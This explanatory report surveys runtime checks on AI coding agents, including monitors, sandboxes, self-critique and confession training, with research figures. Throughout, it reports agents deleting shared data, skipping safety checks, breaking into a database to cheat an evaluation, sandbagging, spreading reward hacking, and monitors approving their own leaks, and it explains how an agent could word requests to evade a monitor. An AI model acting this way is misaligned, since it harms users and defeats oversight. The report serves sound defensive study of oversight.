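# Runtime checks on deployed AI agents: what they catch, what they miss and when they can be trusted

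## What runtime checks are and what they have to stop

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending email or moving data between systems. Each tool call that the agent proposes or carries out is one action. A continuous run on a task is a session, and the full record of a session is its transcript. People increasingly leave agents to work through long sessions alone, so developers add runtime checks. A runtime check, or checker, is anything that judges an agent's actions while the agent is in use, unlike the tests a developer runs before release.

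A checker can be a language model, a fixed program or a person. Checkers differ in when they act and what information they use.

### One command, from proposal to execution

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) draws its examples from the company's internal incident log. In one example, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project, which programmers keep on their own machines (local branches) or share through a server (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague and the user may have meant only the local branches, but the deletion was irreversible.

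The earliest place to intervene is the agent's own conversation. In self-critique, the agent is prompted to judge what it has done or is about to do, for example by checking whether the user authorised the deletion. The agent has the whole context, including the request, the list of branches and its own reasons, but it has also just chosen deletion as the way to do the job.

Ordinary software can intercept the command once the agent proposes it. A rule-based gate is a fixed program, such as a list of permitted commands, that allows or refuses an action without any model's judgement. A rule against deleting remote branches would stop this command whatever the user had meant. Anthropic's Claude Code applies two kinds of rule before any model judges the action. "Deny" rules refuse an action outright, and "ask" rules refer it to a person. According to the product's current documentation, Anthropic's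 *Permission modes*, deny rules apply even in the mode that skips nearly all other permission checks.

If no rule decides whether a command may run, the command can go to a monitor model, a separate model call whose only job is to judge the agent. A monitor model that decides on an action before it runs is called a blocking monitor, and Claude Code's auto mode has one. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. It can compare the delete command with the user's request to "clean up old branches" and find that the request doesn't mention a shared server. Auto mode should block the command for that reason. The agent then receives the refusal and the reason for it, and can look for a safer approach, such as showing the user the list of branches and asking.

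Alternatively, the command can go straight to a person. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Only the user knows what they meant by "old branches", so this is the best-informed check, provided they read the prompt.

Unlike all of these, a sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, and it does not evaluate the action itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox with review. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox that has no network access by default. An agent that needs more access must request it, and in Auto-review mode a second Codex agent assesses the request. Deleting a remote branch requires the network,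 so that command would be reviewed, while an edit to a file in the project folder would not.

Suppose the deletion goes through anyway. A session reviewer, a monitor model that reads the transcript after the actions have run, can alert the branches' owners while a colleague still has a copy, though it cannot restore the branches itself. Unlike a blocking monitor, which judges one command, it can consider the whole session. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while working towards an answer. Others use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states. Either might reveal an intention that the command alone does not.

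### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might propose something harmful. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second is an honest mistake about the facts, such as taking a shared branch for its own. The third is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a file or web page that redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's when it reads them. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

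Overeagerness and honest mistakes, whether from misunderstanding or malfunction, are ordinary failures, in which nobody is trying to defeat the check. Prompt injection and misalignment lead to adversarial failures, in which an outside attacker or the agent itself is trying to get past the check. The branch deletion is an ordinary failure, either overeagerness if the agent knew it was stretching the request or an honest mistake if it did not.

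Users mostly complain about ordinary failures. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. It labels 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions (one report can carry several labels). Nearly four in five caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% were severe. The reports are unverified and were classified by a language model. They also include only what users noticed, so they would miss an agent that hid its actions well.

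Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see misalignment, meaning agents pursuing goals of their own, in practice. Two reports from August 2026 make that statement look out of date. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) pointed to an internal OpenAI agent that had broken into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. That agent's aim came from its assigned task, so its motive looks like extreme overeagerness. But for anyone running a check, an agent that breaks through barriers to finish its task is an adversary, whatever its motive.

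The same ambiguity appears in milder forms in daily work. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent's software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Trębacz and colleagues see a general pressure here, because developers optimise the main agent to complete the task, and an approval step can become another obstacle.

### Why one check can be good at one kind and bad at the other

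An overeager action is hard to catch because it resembles good work. Programmers routinely delete old branches, so a deletion is not suspicious in itself. The checker has to decide whether the user agreed to this particular deletion, which the transcript often does not show. To catch an honest mistake, the checker usually needs a fact that is missing from the transcript, such as who owns the branch. A checker that reads only the messages the agent reads has no better access to that fact. If it also runs on the same trained model, the two may make correlated errors, such as misreading the request in the same way.

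A crude prompt injection, by contrast, tends to produce an action that doesn't fit any honest request, such as sending a file of passwords to a stranger's website. When Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on artificial cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected actions that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The gap depends on which injections are counted. The denial rate for injections fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, mostly because Auto-review let through cases it rated as not serious, and the researchers often agreed with it.

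Those percentages are also a better guide to future performance for ordinary failures than for attacks. Ordinary failures do not depend on the checker, so its record on past cases is a fair guide to similar ones in future. An adversary, however, can choose its cases and try again. If a checker lets through 17% of dangerous actions and an agent tries three variants of a forbidden one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, assuming the outcomes are independent. After twenty variants it is about 98%. Real attempts are not independent, since a checker that refuses one command will probably refuse a near copy, but someone who learns where the checker is weak will do better than chance. This is one reason to limit retries. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

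Fixed rules have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. No argument can change what a deny rule blocks, so within its scope it works as well against an attacker as against a clumsy agent. But it also blocks the deletion of remote branches when the user really did want them gone.

### Four numbers, and a million actions

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that a checker lets through. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that it catches, or one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. Coverage is the share of an agent's activity that is visible to the checker.

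Published recall figures cover only the cases that reached the checker, so it is easy to overlook coverage, the share of actions that the checker examines. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Auto-review examined 720 of 10,000 actions, a coverage of 7.2%, and denied seven. The other 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. That coverage is reasonable if the sandbox confines any harm those actions could do. If some dangerous actions never reach a checker, the share it stops is its recall multiplied by the share it receives. A monitor with 83% recall that receives only half of the dangerous actions therefore stops about 42% of all dangerous actions.

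In a hypothetical example, an agent or a company's fleet of agents takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A checker covers all of them, with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026.

| | Checker blocks | Checker allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

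The checker catches most of the danger and disturbs only one harmless action in 250. Yet of its roughly 4,083 blocks, 83 are correct, which is about 2%. This share is the checker's precision, and it depends on how common danger is:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all actions that are dangerous), r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, harmless actions so outnumber dangerous ones that even a small f makes most blocks false alarms. Better recall hardly improves precision, which would still be about 2.4% if the checker caught all 100 dangerous actions. Cutting false alarms to a tenth, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to about 17%. For half of the blocks to be correct at the original error rates, about one action in 200 would have to be dangerous.

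How much this matters depends on what happens after a block. If the agent gets a refusal and tries something else, a false alarm causes only one retry, and 4,000 false alarms in a million actions are tolerable. If each block sends an alert to a person, that person reads about 49 alerts to find one real problem and will soon stop reading closely.

Zhang's work for the research organisation Transluce gives a rough idea of whether 100 in a million is realistic. Zhang used language-model judges to search 8,600 real coding sessions for misconduct that was flagrant or had serious consequences. In a public dataset, agents weakened monitoring or review without permission to this degree in 1.9% of sessions, and misrepresented their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own traffic, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. If each session has a hundred actions and each bad session has one severe action, a 2% rate comes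 to 200 severe actions in a million. At the rates in Transluce's own traffic, there would be close to none.

Rarity makes recall hard to measure too. The 17 misses in the table are among almost 996,000 unlabelled allowed actions. An auditor who checked 10,000 of these at random would most likely find no misses. Developers therefore collect dangerous actions on purpose, but the collections are small or artificial. Anthropic's 17% figure is based on 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harm that nobody noticed.

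Counting misconduct with a monitor raises a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its monitor for cheating against examples that people had identified by hand, and still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building detectable opportunities to cheat into a set of programming tasks, so that a program can recognise each cheat without relying on a human or a model to judge it. The count is reliable, but it covers only the planted opportunities.

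### How much work the agent leaves to the checker

The base rate depends partly on the agent, and current agents differ widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and details of the test. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In a case similar to the branch deletion, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report.

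| Model behind the agent | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

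Small differences in this ranking mean little, because the test repeats each variant only five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates in 25 chosen scenarios also don't carry over to everyday work. But the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking does matter. In 1,000 such runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in eight, and the same checker, with its 17% miss rate, would miss about one. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat in 628, and the checker would miss about 107. To miss only one of those, the checker would need a miss rate of about 0.2%.

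An agent's rate of bad actions can also change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A checker may therefore face few bad actions one day and many the next, even with the same model and the same tasks.

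### Assurance

A company wants assurance from a checker, meaning justified confidence that it will stop harm where the agent actually works. A good score on a test set is evidence for that, but sometimes weak evidence. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor's miss rate on artificial attacks falls from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Less malicious actions aren't necessarily easier to catch, since the monitor had missed 17% of the real overeager actions from March, which involved no malice.

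A test of whether a monitor would stop the branch deletion should use vague requests from real users, commands that actually reach the monitor, and enough information to tell whose branches would be deleted. Even a good score on that test would not show that the monitor can stop an agent that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against such a model, which could word its request to look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

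## Asking an agent to judge its own actions

Self-critique requires fewer resources than any other runtime check because it needs no second system. The developer adds a question to the agent's conversation and acts on the answer. An agent asked about the branch deletion is judging a step it has just chosen. How much this distorts its judgement depends on where in the conversation the question appears.

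### Three places to put the question

A conversation with a language model alternates between user turns, sent by a person or program, and assistant turns, written by the model. The developer can ask for a verdict in three ways.

- **Same turn.** One prompt asks for the action and the verdict together. The model writes the delete command and then, in the same response, a risk score from 0 to 10.
- **Follow-up turn.** The model writes the command and stops. The program adds a user message asking for a rating of the action above, and the model replies in a new assistant turn.
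- **Fresh context.** The program opens a new conversation and pastes the command into a user turn, along with whatever else the judge needs, such as the user's request. The same trained model gives the rating, but nothing in the new conversation marks the command as its own work.

A fresh-context judge is, strictly speaking, a monitor model rather than a form of self-critique. It is a same-weights checker because it runs on the agent's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The production monitors in Claude Code and Codex also work in a separate context.

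Developers have good reasons to prefer the first two formats, which are easy to build and let the judge work with the whole session already in its context. They also take little extra compute. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate values for each word or part of a word, and the server can keep these in a store called the KV cache. When a follow-up question comes at the end of a long session, the server can reuse the cache and process only the question. A fresh context arranges the text differently, so the server has to process most of it again.

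An agent judging its own action may also have an advantage over an outside judge, which has only the text. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model answering in the same conversation can draw on the internal computation that produced the action, including anything it never wrote down.

### What research on self-correction found

Well before agents were widely used, researchers asked models to check their own answers, mostly to mathematics and quiz questions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying.

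A model that leaves an error in place may not know the right answer, or it may know and fail to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contained the mistake (in the simplest case, that 1 + 1 is 3). In the other, the mistake stood in the model's own answer, and the model could carry on writing. Tsui then compared how often the model recovered:

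blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui tested 14 open-source models and found that they could fix errors that seemed to be the user's, but mostly didn't fix the same errors when they seemed to be the model's own. The models' average blind spot, meaning the relative drop in accuracy when the error seems to be the model's own, was 64.5%. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 90% of the time when the mistake seems to be the user's, but 32% of the time when it seems to be its own, would have a blind spot of about 64%.

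Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, in which answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models, which learn from long texts with frequent self-corrections, had little or no blind spot.

The 64.5% figure is specific to the experiment, as Tsui acknowledges, and doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in use. When Tsui showed models errors they had made unprompted, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Changing the apparent author made no difference for the rest, possibly because the models lacked the knowledge to recognize those errors. If so, a fresh context wouldn't help, which would limit the assurance that a checker with the same weights can add.

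By 2026 the general pessimism of Huang and colleagues had given way to the view that self-correction helps on some tasks and not others. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers on several benchmarks. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On harder reasoning questions, revision spoiled more answers relative to the number it fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, corrected 12.75% of its answers on one multiple-choice set and spoiled 13.25%, so its accuracy fell slightly. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained little on most tasks, perhaps because it had already caught its mistakes while reasoning.

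If that pattern carries over to agents, self-critique should work best on questions that can be answered from the transcript, such as whether a command touches a remote server. It should be less reliable in judging whether a user who wrote "clean up old branches" meant the shared ones, because the transcript doesn't contain the answer.

### The same action in two conversations

Quiz answers are a poor substitute for an agent's actions, and an agent's developer wants a usable verdict more than a better answer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested all three formats as monitors, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The study held each action fixed and changed only how the conversation presented it, so any change in the rating had to come from the presentation rather than the action's quality or style. Models tended to rate an action as safer or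 more correct when the conversation implied that they had taken it, which the paper calls self-attribution bias.

The main experiments covered two coding datasets and two computer-use datasets:

| Setting | The action | The judge's task |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch (a proposed code change) for a real software problem | Rate how correct it is |
| Code risk | A patch with a security flaw, written after the model followed instructions planted in the code | Rate the risk, or decide whether to approve it |
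| Company email | Forwarding confidential documents to outsiders while under threat of replacement | Rate the risk |
| General computer use | Responses to 200 scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails | Rate the risk |

An action can count as a model's "own" because the model produced it or because the conversation implies that it did. Khullar and colleagues varied these separately. They could put another model's patch in an assistant turn, so that the judge appeared to have written it, or put the judge's own patch in a user turn, so that it appeared to come from elsewhere. A test is on-policy if the model judges actions it has just produced, and off-policy if the actions come from any other source.

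For code correctness, the researchers checked whether each patch worked by running the software project's own tests. They then used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

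The judge scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated its own patch in a follow-up turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. The share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. These aren't miss rates, because a miss rate depends on the score at which the developer decides to block. The drop came mainly from inflated ratings for failed patches, which are the ones a check is meant to catch. Ratings for working patches moved less.

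The effect was starker in the security tests. In one setting, self-attribution made a judge five times as likely to approve a patch compromised by the planted instructions. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

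Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but the tasks differ. Tsui's models could correct a definite error while still working on the answer, whereas Khullar's had to grade an action they had already finished.

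#### Does it matter if the prompt names the author?

To test whether the judge is lenient because it knows who wrote the patch, Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in a user turn and changed only the stated author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody. Ratings shifted by large amounts only when the patch was in an assistant turn.

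A half-point difference may still be a real effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. They labelled each set as either the model's own selection or another language model's. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label, by about 0.4 points on average, whether or not the label was true. That is roughly 7% of the scale, compared with up to 5% in Khullar's experiment, so the two results are closer than they first look.

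Story ingredients have no correct rating, and a prompt's wording may matter more when a case is unclear. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports a related effect on records of agents' work that were deliberately ambiguous about what had gone wrong. The same model read each record twice, once told to reflect on its own conduct and once told to audit from outside. It tended to blame circumstances when reflecting and the agent when auditing. Judging what a user meant by "old branches" is much more like judging these records than like finding a security flaw, which is a fact about the code. A developer who moves the judge to a fresh context therefore has some reason to leave the author's name out of the prompt as well.

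#### Why ordinary testing hides the problem

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of actions, because labelling examples is expensive and a shared set allows fair comparisons. The model under test rarely produced those actions itself. On patches that the judge's model hadn't written, the same-turn and follow-up formats both scored 0.99, as high as the fresh context had scored. A developer who saw only that result would see no reason to use a fresh context, and would set the blocking threshold for a better judge than the one they deploy.

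The bias still appeared in some off-policy tests. The 200 general computer-use scenarios all came from outside the judge's model, but ratings still shifted when the conversation presented the actions as the judge's own. In the coding tests, though, the effect was concentrated where a model judged its own output.

Nobody yet knows the mechanism. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing something acts as a commitment, and that training a model to behave as a coherent agent may distort its later evaluations. Tsui found a more concrete lead in two small models, a pattern of internal activity that distinguished text in the model's own turn from text in the user's turn. Shifting the activity towards the "user's turn" state made the models correct more of their own errors.

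Neither account requires a model that is trying to protect itself, though in practice the result resembles collusion between an agent and its monitor. Khullar and colleagues therefore warn that such failures can still occur when deliberate scheming has been ruled out, and that finding them isn't strong evidence of scheming.

#### How far the fresh context helps

The study's datasets and prompts are simple, and none of its experiments covers a realistic session of many steps or the summarising that systems do when a transcript grows too long. The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the size of the effect in current agents is an open question.

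Khullar and colleagues recommend an easy remedy, which is to copy the transcript and the action into a new context and ask for the judgment there. For anyone who keeps a follow-up format because of its low cost, they advise against relying mainly on off-policy tests.

A small test on ordinary mistakes gives weaker support for reviewing in a fresh session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, planted 150 errors in them, and had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The fresh session clearly beat only a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7% because the extra pass mostly added false findings.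 No review format found more than 29% of the errors.

The errors in Song's experiment were off-policy, meaning the model hadn't made them itself, and Khullar's coding results suggest we should expect little difference in that case. So the experiment doesn't contradict the remedy, but it does show that a reviewer can still be weak after a fresh context removes one bias.

### Liking one's own style is a different bias

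Self-attribution bias, in which a judge rates the same action differently in different conversations, is distinct from the better-known self-preference bias, which is a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models or people. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked the strength of self-preference to the model's ability to recognize its own text. The distinction matters in practice because moving an action to a fresh context removes the cue that the judge produced it but leaves its style and content unchanged.

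Researchers disagree about how much models favour their own answers when acting as judges. A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is better, or because it is guessing, since a judge that got a hard question wrong is less able to compare two answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it is not favouring its own answer. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. The remainder varied between models. On a test of general helpfulness, the control reduced the measured bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 39.1% to 6.8%, while Gemma 2 9B kept a bias of 22.9%.

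The blind half of Chae and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. With no labels, self-preference disappeared after controls for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. However, the judges rated selections from a fixed list, so a model's writing style could not affect the ratings.

Newer models still favour their own work when they judge full answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank the eight anonymous answers to each question. They compared the rank each answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven, to cancel out the answer's quality. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing which model wrote each answer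 made the preference slightly smaller.

A model may favor its own answers because they match its beliefs, rather than because it wrote them. If it believes a certain drug is the right choice, it will recommend that drug and then approve of an answer that recommends it. This explanation is more worrying for a runtime check, because the judge would share the agent's mistaken beliefs even if the developer carefully hid who wrote the answer. The ranks don't translate into miss rates, since a checker usually judges a single action with nothing to compare it with.

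### Training a model to confess

A developer can also try to train a model to report on itself honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After the model answers, the developer sends a message requesting a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, including implied ones, assesses whether the answer followed each of them, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.

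Asking for a confession differs from asking an ordinary follow-up question because the model is trained with a separate reward for confessing honestly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. OpenAI scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets more reward if it admits to cheating.

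In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily do this, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the real length, which could fool a judge model that counted badly. It then admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. As training against this weak judge continued, the model got better at fooling it in the main answers. Its confessions also became more accurate, although the same judge was scoring them, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures on the task.

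#### Why admitting can be easier than behaving

Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing expected rewards. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the trick, and checking one admitted fault is far easier than searching a whole answer for unknown ones. The judge doesn't need to know the truth in advance, so a developer can add confessions to any training task.

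The argument depends on OpenAI's stated assumption that an honest account is generally easier to produce than a convincing false one. If a model's false accounts persuaded the judge more often than its true ones, the same training would reward lying. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and has not yet trained confessions at large scale.

#### What 4.4% means

OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the miss rate (the share of misbehaviour left unconfessed) is higher. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%.

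In the follow-up by Barak and colleagues, training made the model much more likely to admit a failed objective outright when it had misbehaved. Its reports were mostly right even before training when it had behaved well. The exception to the improvement was a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Many of the apparent failures on that test were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain why.

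Almost all the missed confessions that OpenAI examined came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This suggests that confessions catch knowing violations more reliably than honest mistakes. If an agent told to "clean up old branches" deleted branches on a shared server, it might well confess if it knew it was stretching the instruction, but not if it thought the branches were the user's own. Either way, the branches would already be gone, because the model confesses only after it has acted.

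#### Reports without the training

Simply asking for a self-report seems to achieve much less. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 artificial logs in which an agent had sent a database query and never received the results. The user then asked a question that only the missing results could answer. Rocchia told the model to answer and to attach a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

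In 30 cases, both the answer and the record mentioned the gap. In the other 70, neither did, and every record declared that nothing was outstanding. Yet when Rocchia asked the same model directly whether any tool call had failed to return its data, it said yes for every log. The model could find the problem when asked about it specifically, but an open invitation to disclose problems didn't prompt it to look.

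The experiment tested one model on one kind of log, and Rocchia wrote the tool whose record format it used. It also differed from OpenAI's method in timing as well as training, because the model wrote the record along with the answer instead of afterwards. Still, a developer can easily use an ordinary program to check whether every query returned, instead of relying on the model's account.

Other work supports the idea that training makes models' self-reports more honest. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit simple factual errors and then questioned them about hidden objectives. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, against 0 for the untrained model, which lied under the same questioning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes keeping the honest reporter in an add-on set of weights that is inactive while the model does its main work. Training the reporter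 then can't change how the model behaves on the task, as it could if the same weights did both.

#### False confessions

Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B falsely claimed four traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for 0% to 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question. One model with no implanted fault still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, whose details largely followed from the question.

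Even the lower rates of false admission matter when real misconduct is rare. If a company requested a confession after each of 10,000 sessions, and 2.5% of the harmless ones produced a false admission, it would have about 250 false admissions to investigate. Rates from questions about character traits may not carry over to reports on specific actions, so a developer would need to measure the rate for those reports before sending confessions to a person.

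Barak and colleagues have proposed what may be the most useful experiment, which is to test whether a model's confessions are more accurate when it reports on its own transcript than on another model's. They might be, because a model can draw on the computation behind the actions only when the actions are its own. Khullar and colleagues found that untrained judges rate their own actions less accurately, despite having that access. It is unknown whether confession training reverses this result.

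## Monitor models that approve or block each action

A blocking monitor can stop the command before it runs, whereas a confession comes too late to save the shared branches. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents with a blocking monitor and have described how theirs work, so we can follow one action through each system and see where errors arise.

### An action's route through auto mode

In auto mode, most of Claude Code's actions never reach the monitor. The agent can read and search files, and edit most files in the project folder, without any model's approval. Anthropic reasons that reading changes nothing and that programmers can review edits through version control, the software that records changes to a project. The monitor reviews the rest, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere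 on the computer. The command to delete remote branches is a shell command, so it goes to the monitor.

A user's own rules can also let commands skip the monitor. Some users approve every command that starts with "python". This saves clicking but allows almost any action, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Auto mode suspends rules this broad and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests.

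The monitor works in two stages. In stage 1, it reads the session so far and the proposed action, then answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the action should be blocked, without writing any reasoning. It is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it answers "no", the action runs. If it answers "yes", it reads the same material again, this time with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only this second verdict can block the action.

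This saves money, since most actions need only a one-word answer, which is cheap to generate. The two prompts are identical up to the last instruction, so the server can also reuse nearly all of its stage 1 computation in stage 2. But stage 2 only checks the actions that stage 1 flagged. It can release some of them, but the two stages together will miss at least as many dangerous actions as stage 1 does alone, so stage 1 has to flag actions even on weak evidence of danger.

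### Deciding whether the user agreed

The monitor's instructions include a list of things to block, which had more than twenty rules in March 2026. The rules covered destroying data or sending it to outsiders, weakening security (for example by turning off logging), running code from unknown sources, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. A short list of exceptions allowed routine steps that would otherwise match a rule, such as installing a software package the project already lists as a requirement.

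A risky action may still be what the user wants. Anthropic's current documentation therefore separates hard blocks, which the user's permission can't lift, from soft blocks, which the user can lift by asking for the exact action. Sending private data to outsiders is a hard block. A force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, is a soft block, so the agent may do it if the user says "force-push this branch" but not if the user only says "clean up the repo".

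The standard for consent is strict. According to Anthropic's description of the permission modes, a user who writes only "you can force-push" has not lifted the block, because the message doesn't name the branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user says it applies from then on. For the branch deletion, "clean up old branches" would not be enough, because it names neither the branches nor the server.

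Anything the agent decides for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is a sensible defence against overeagerness, but it guarantees some false alarms, because people delegate work partly to avoid spelling out each step. Someone who writes "clean up old branches" may be happy for the agent to decide which ones.

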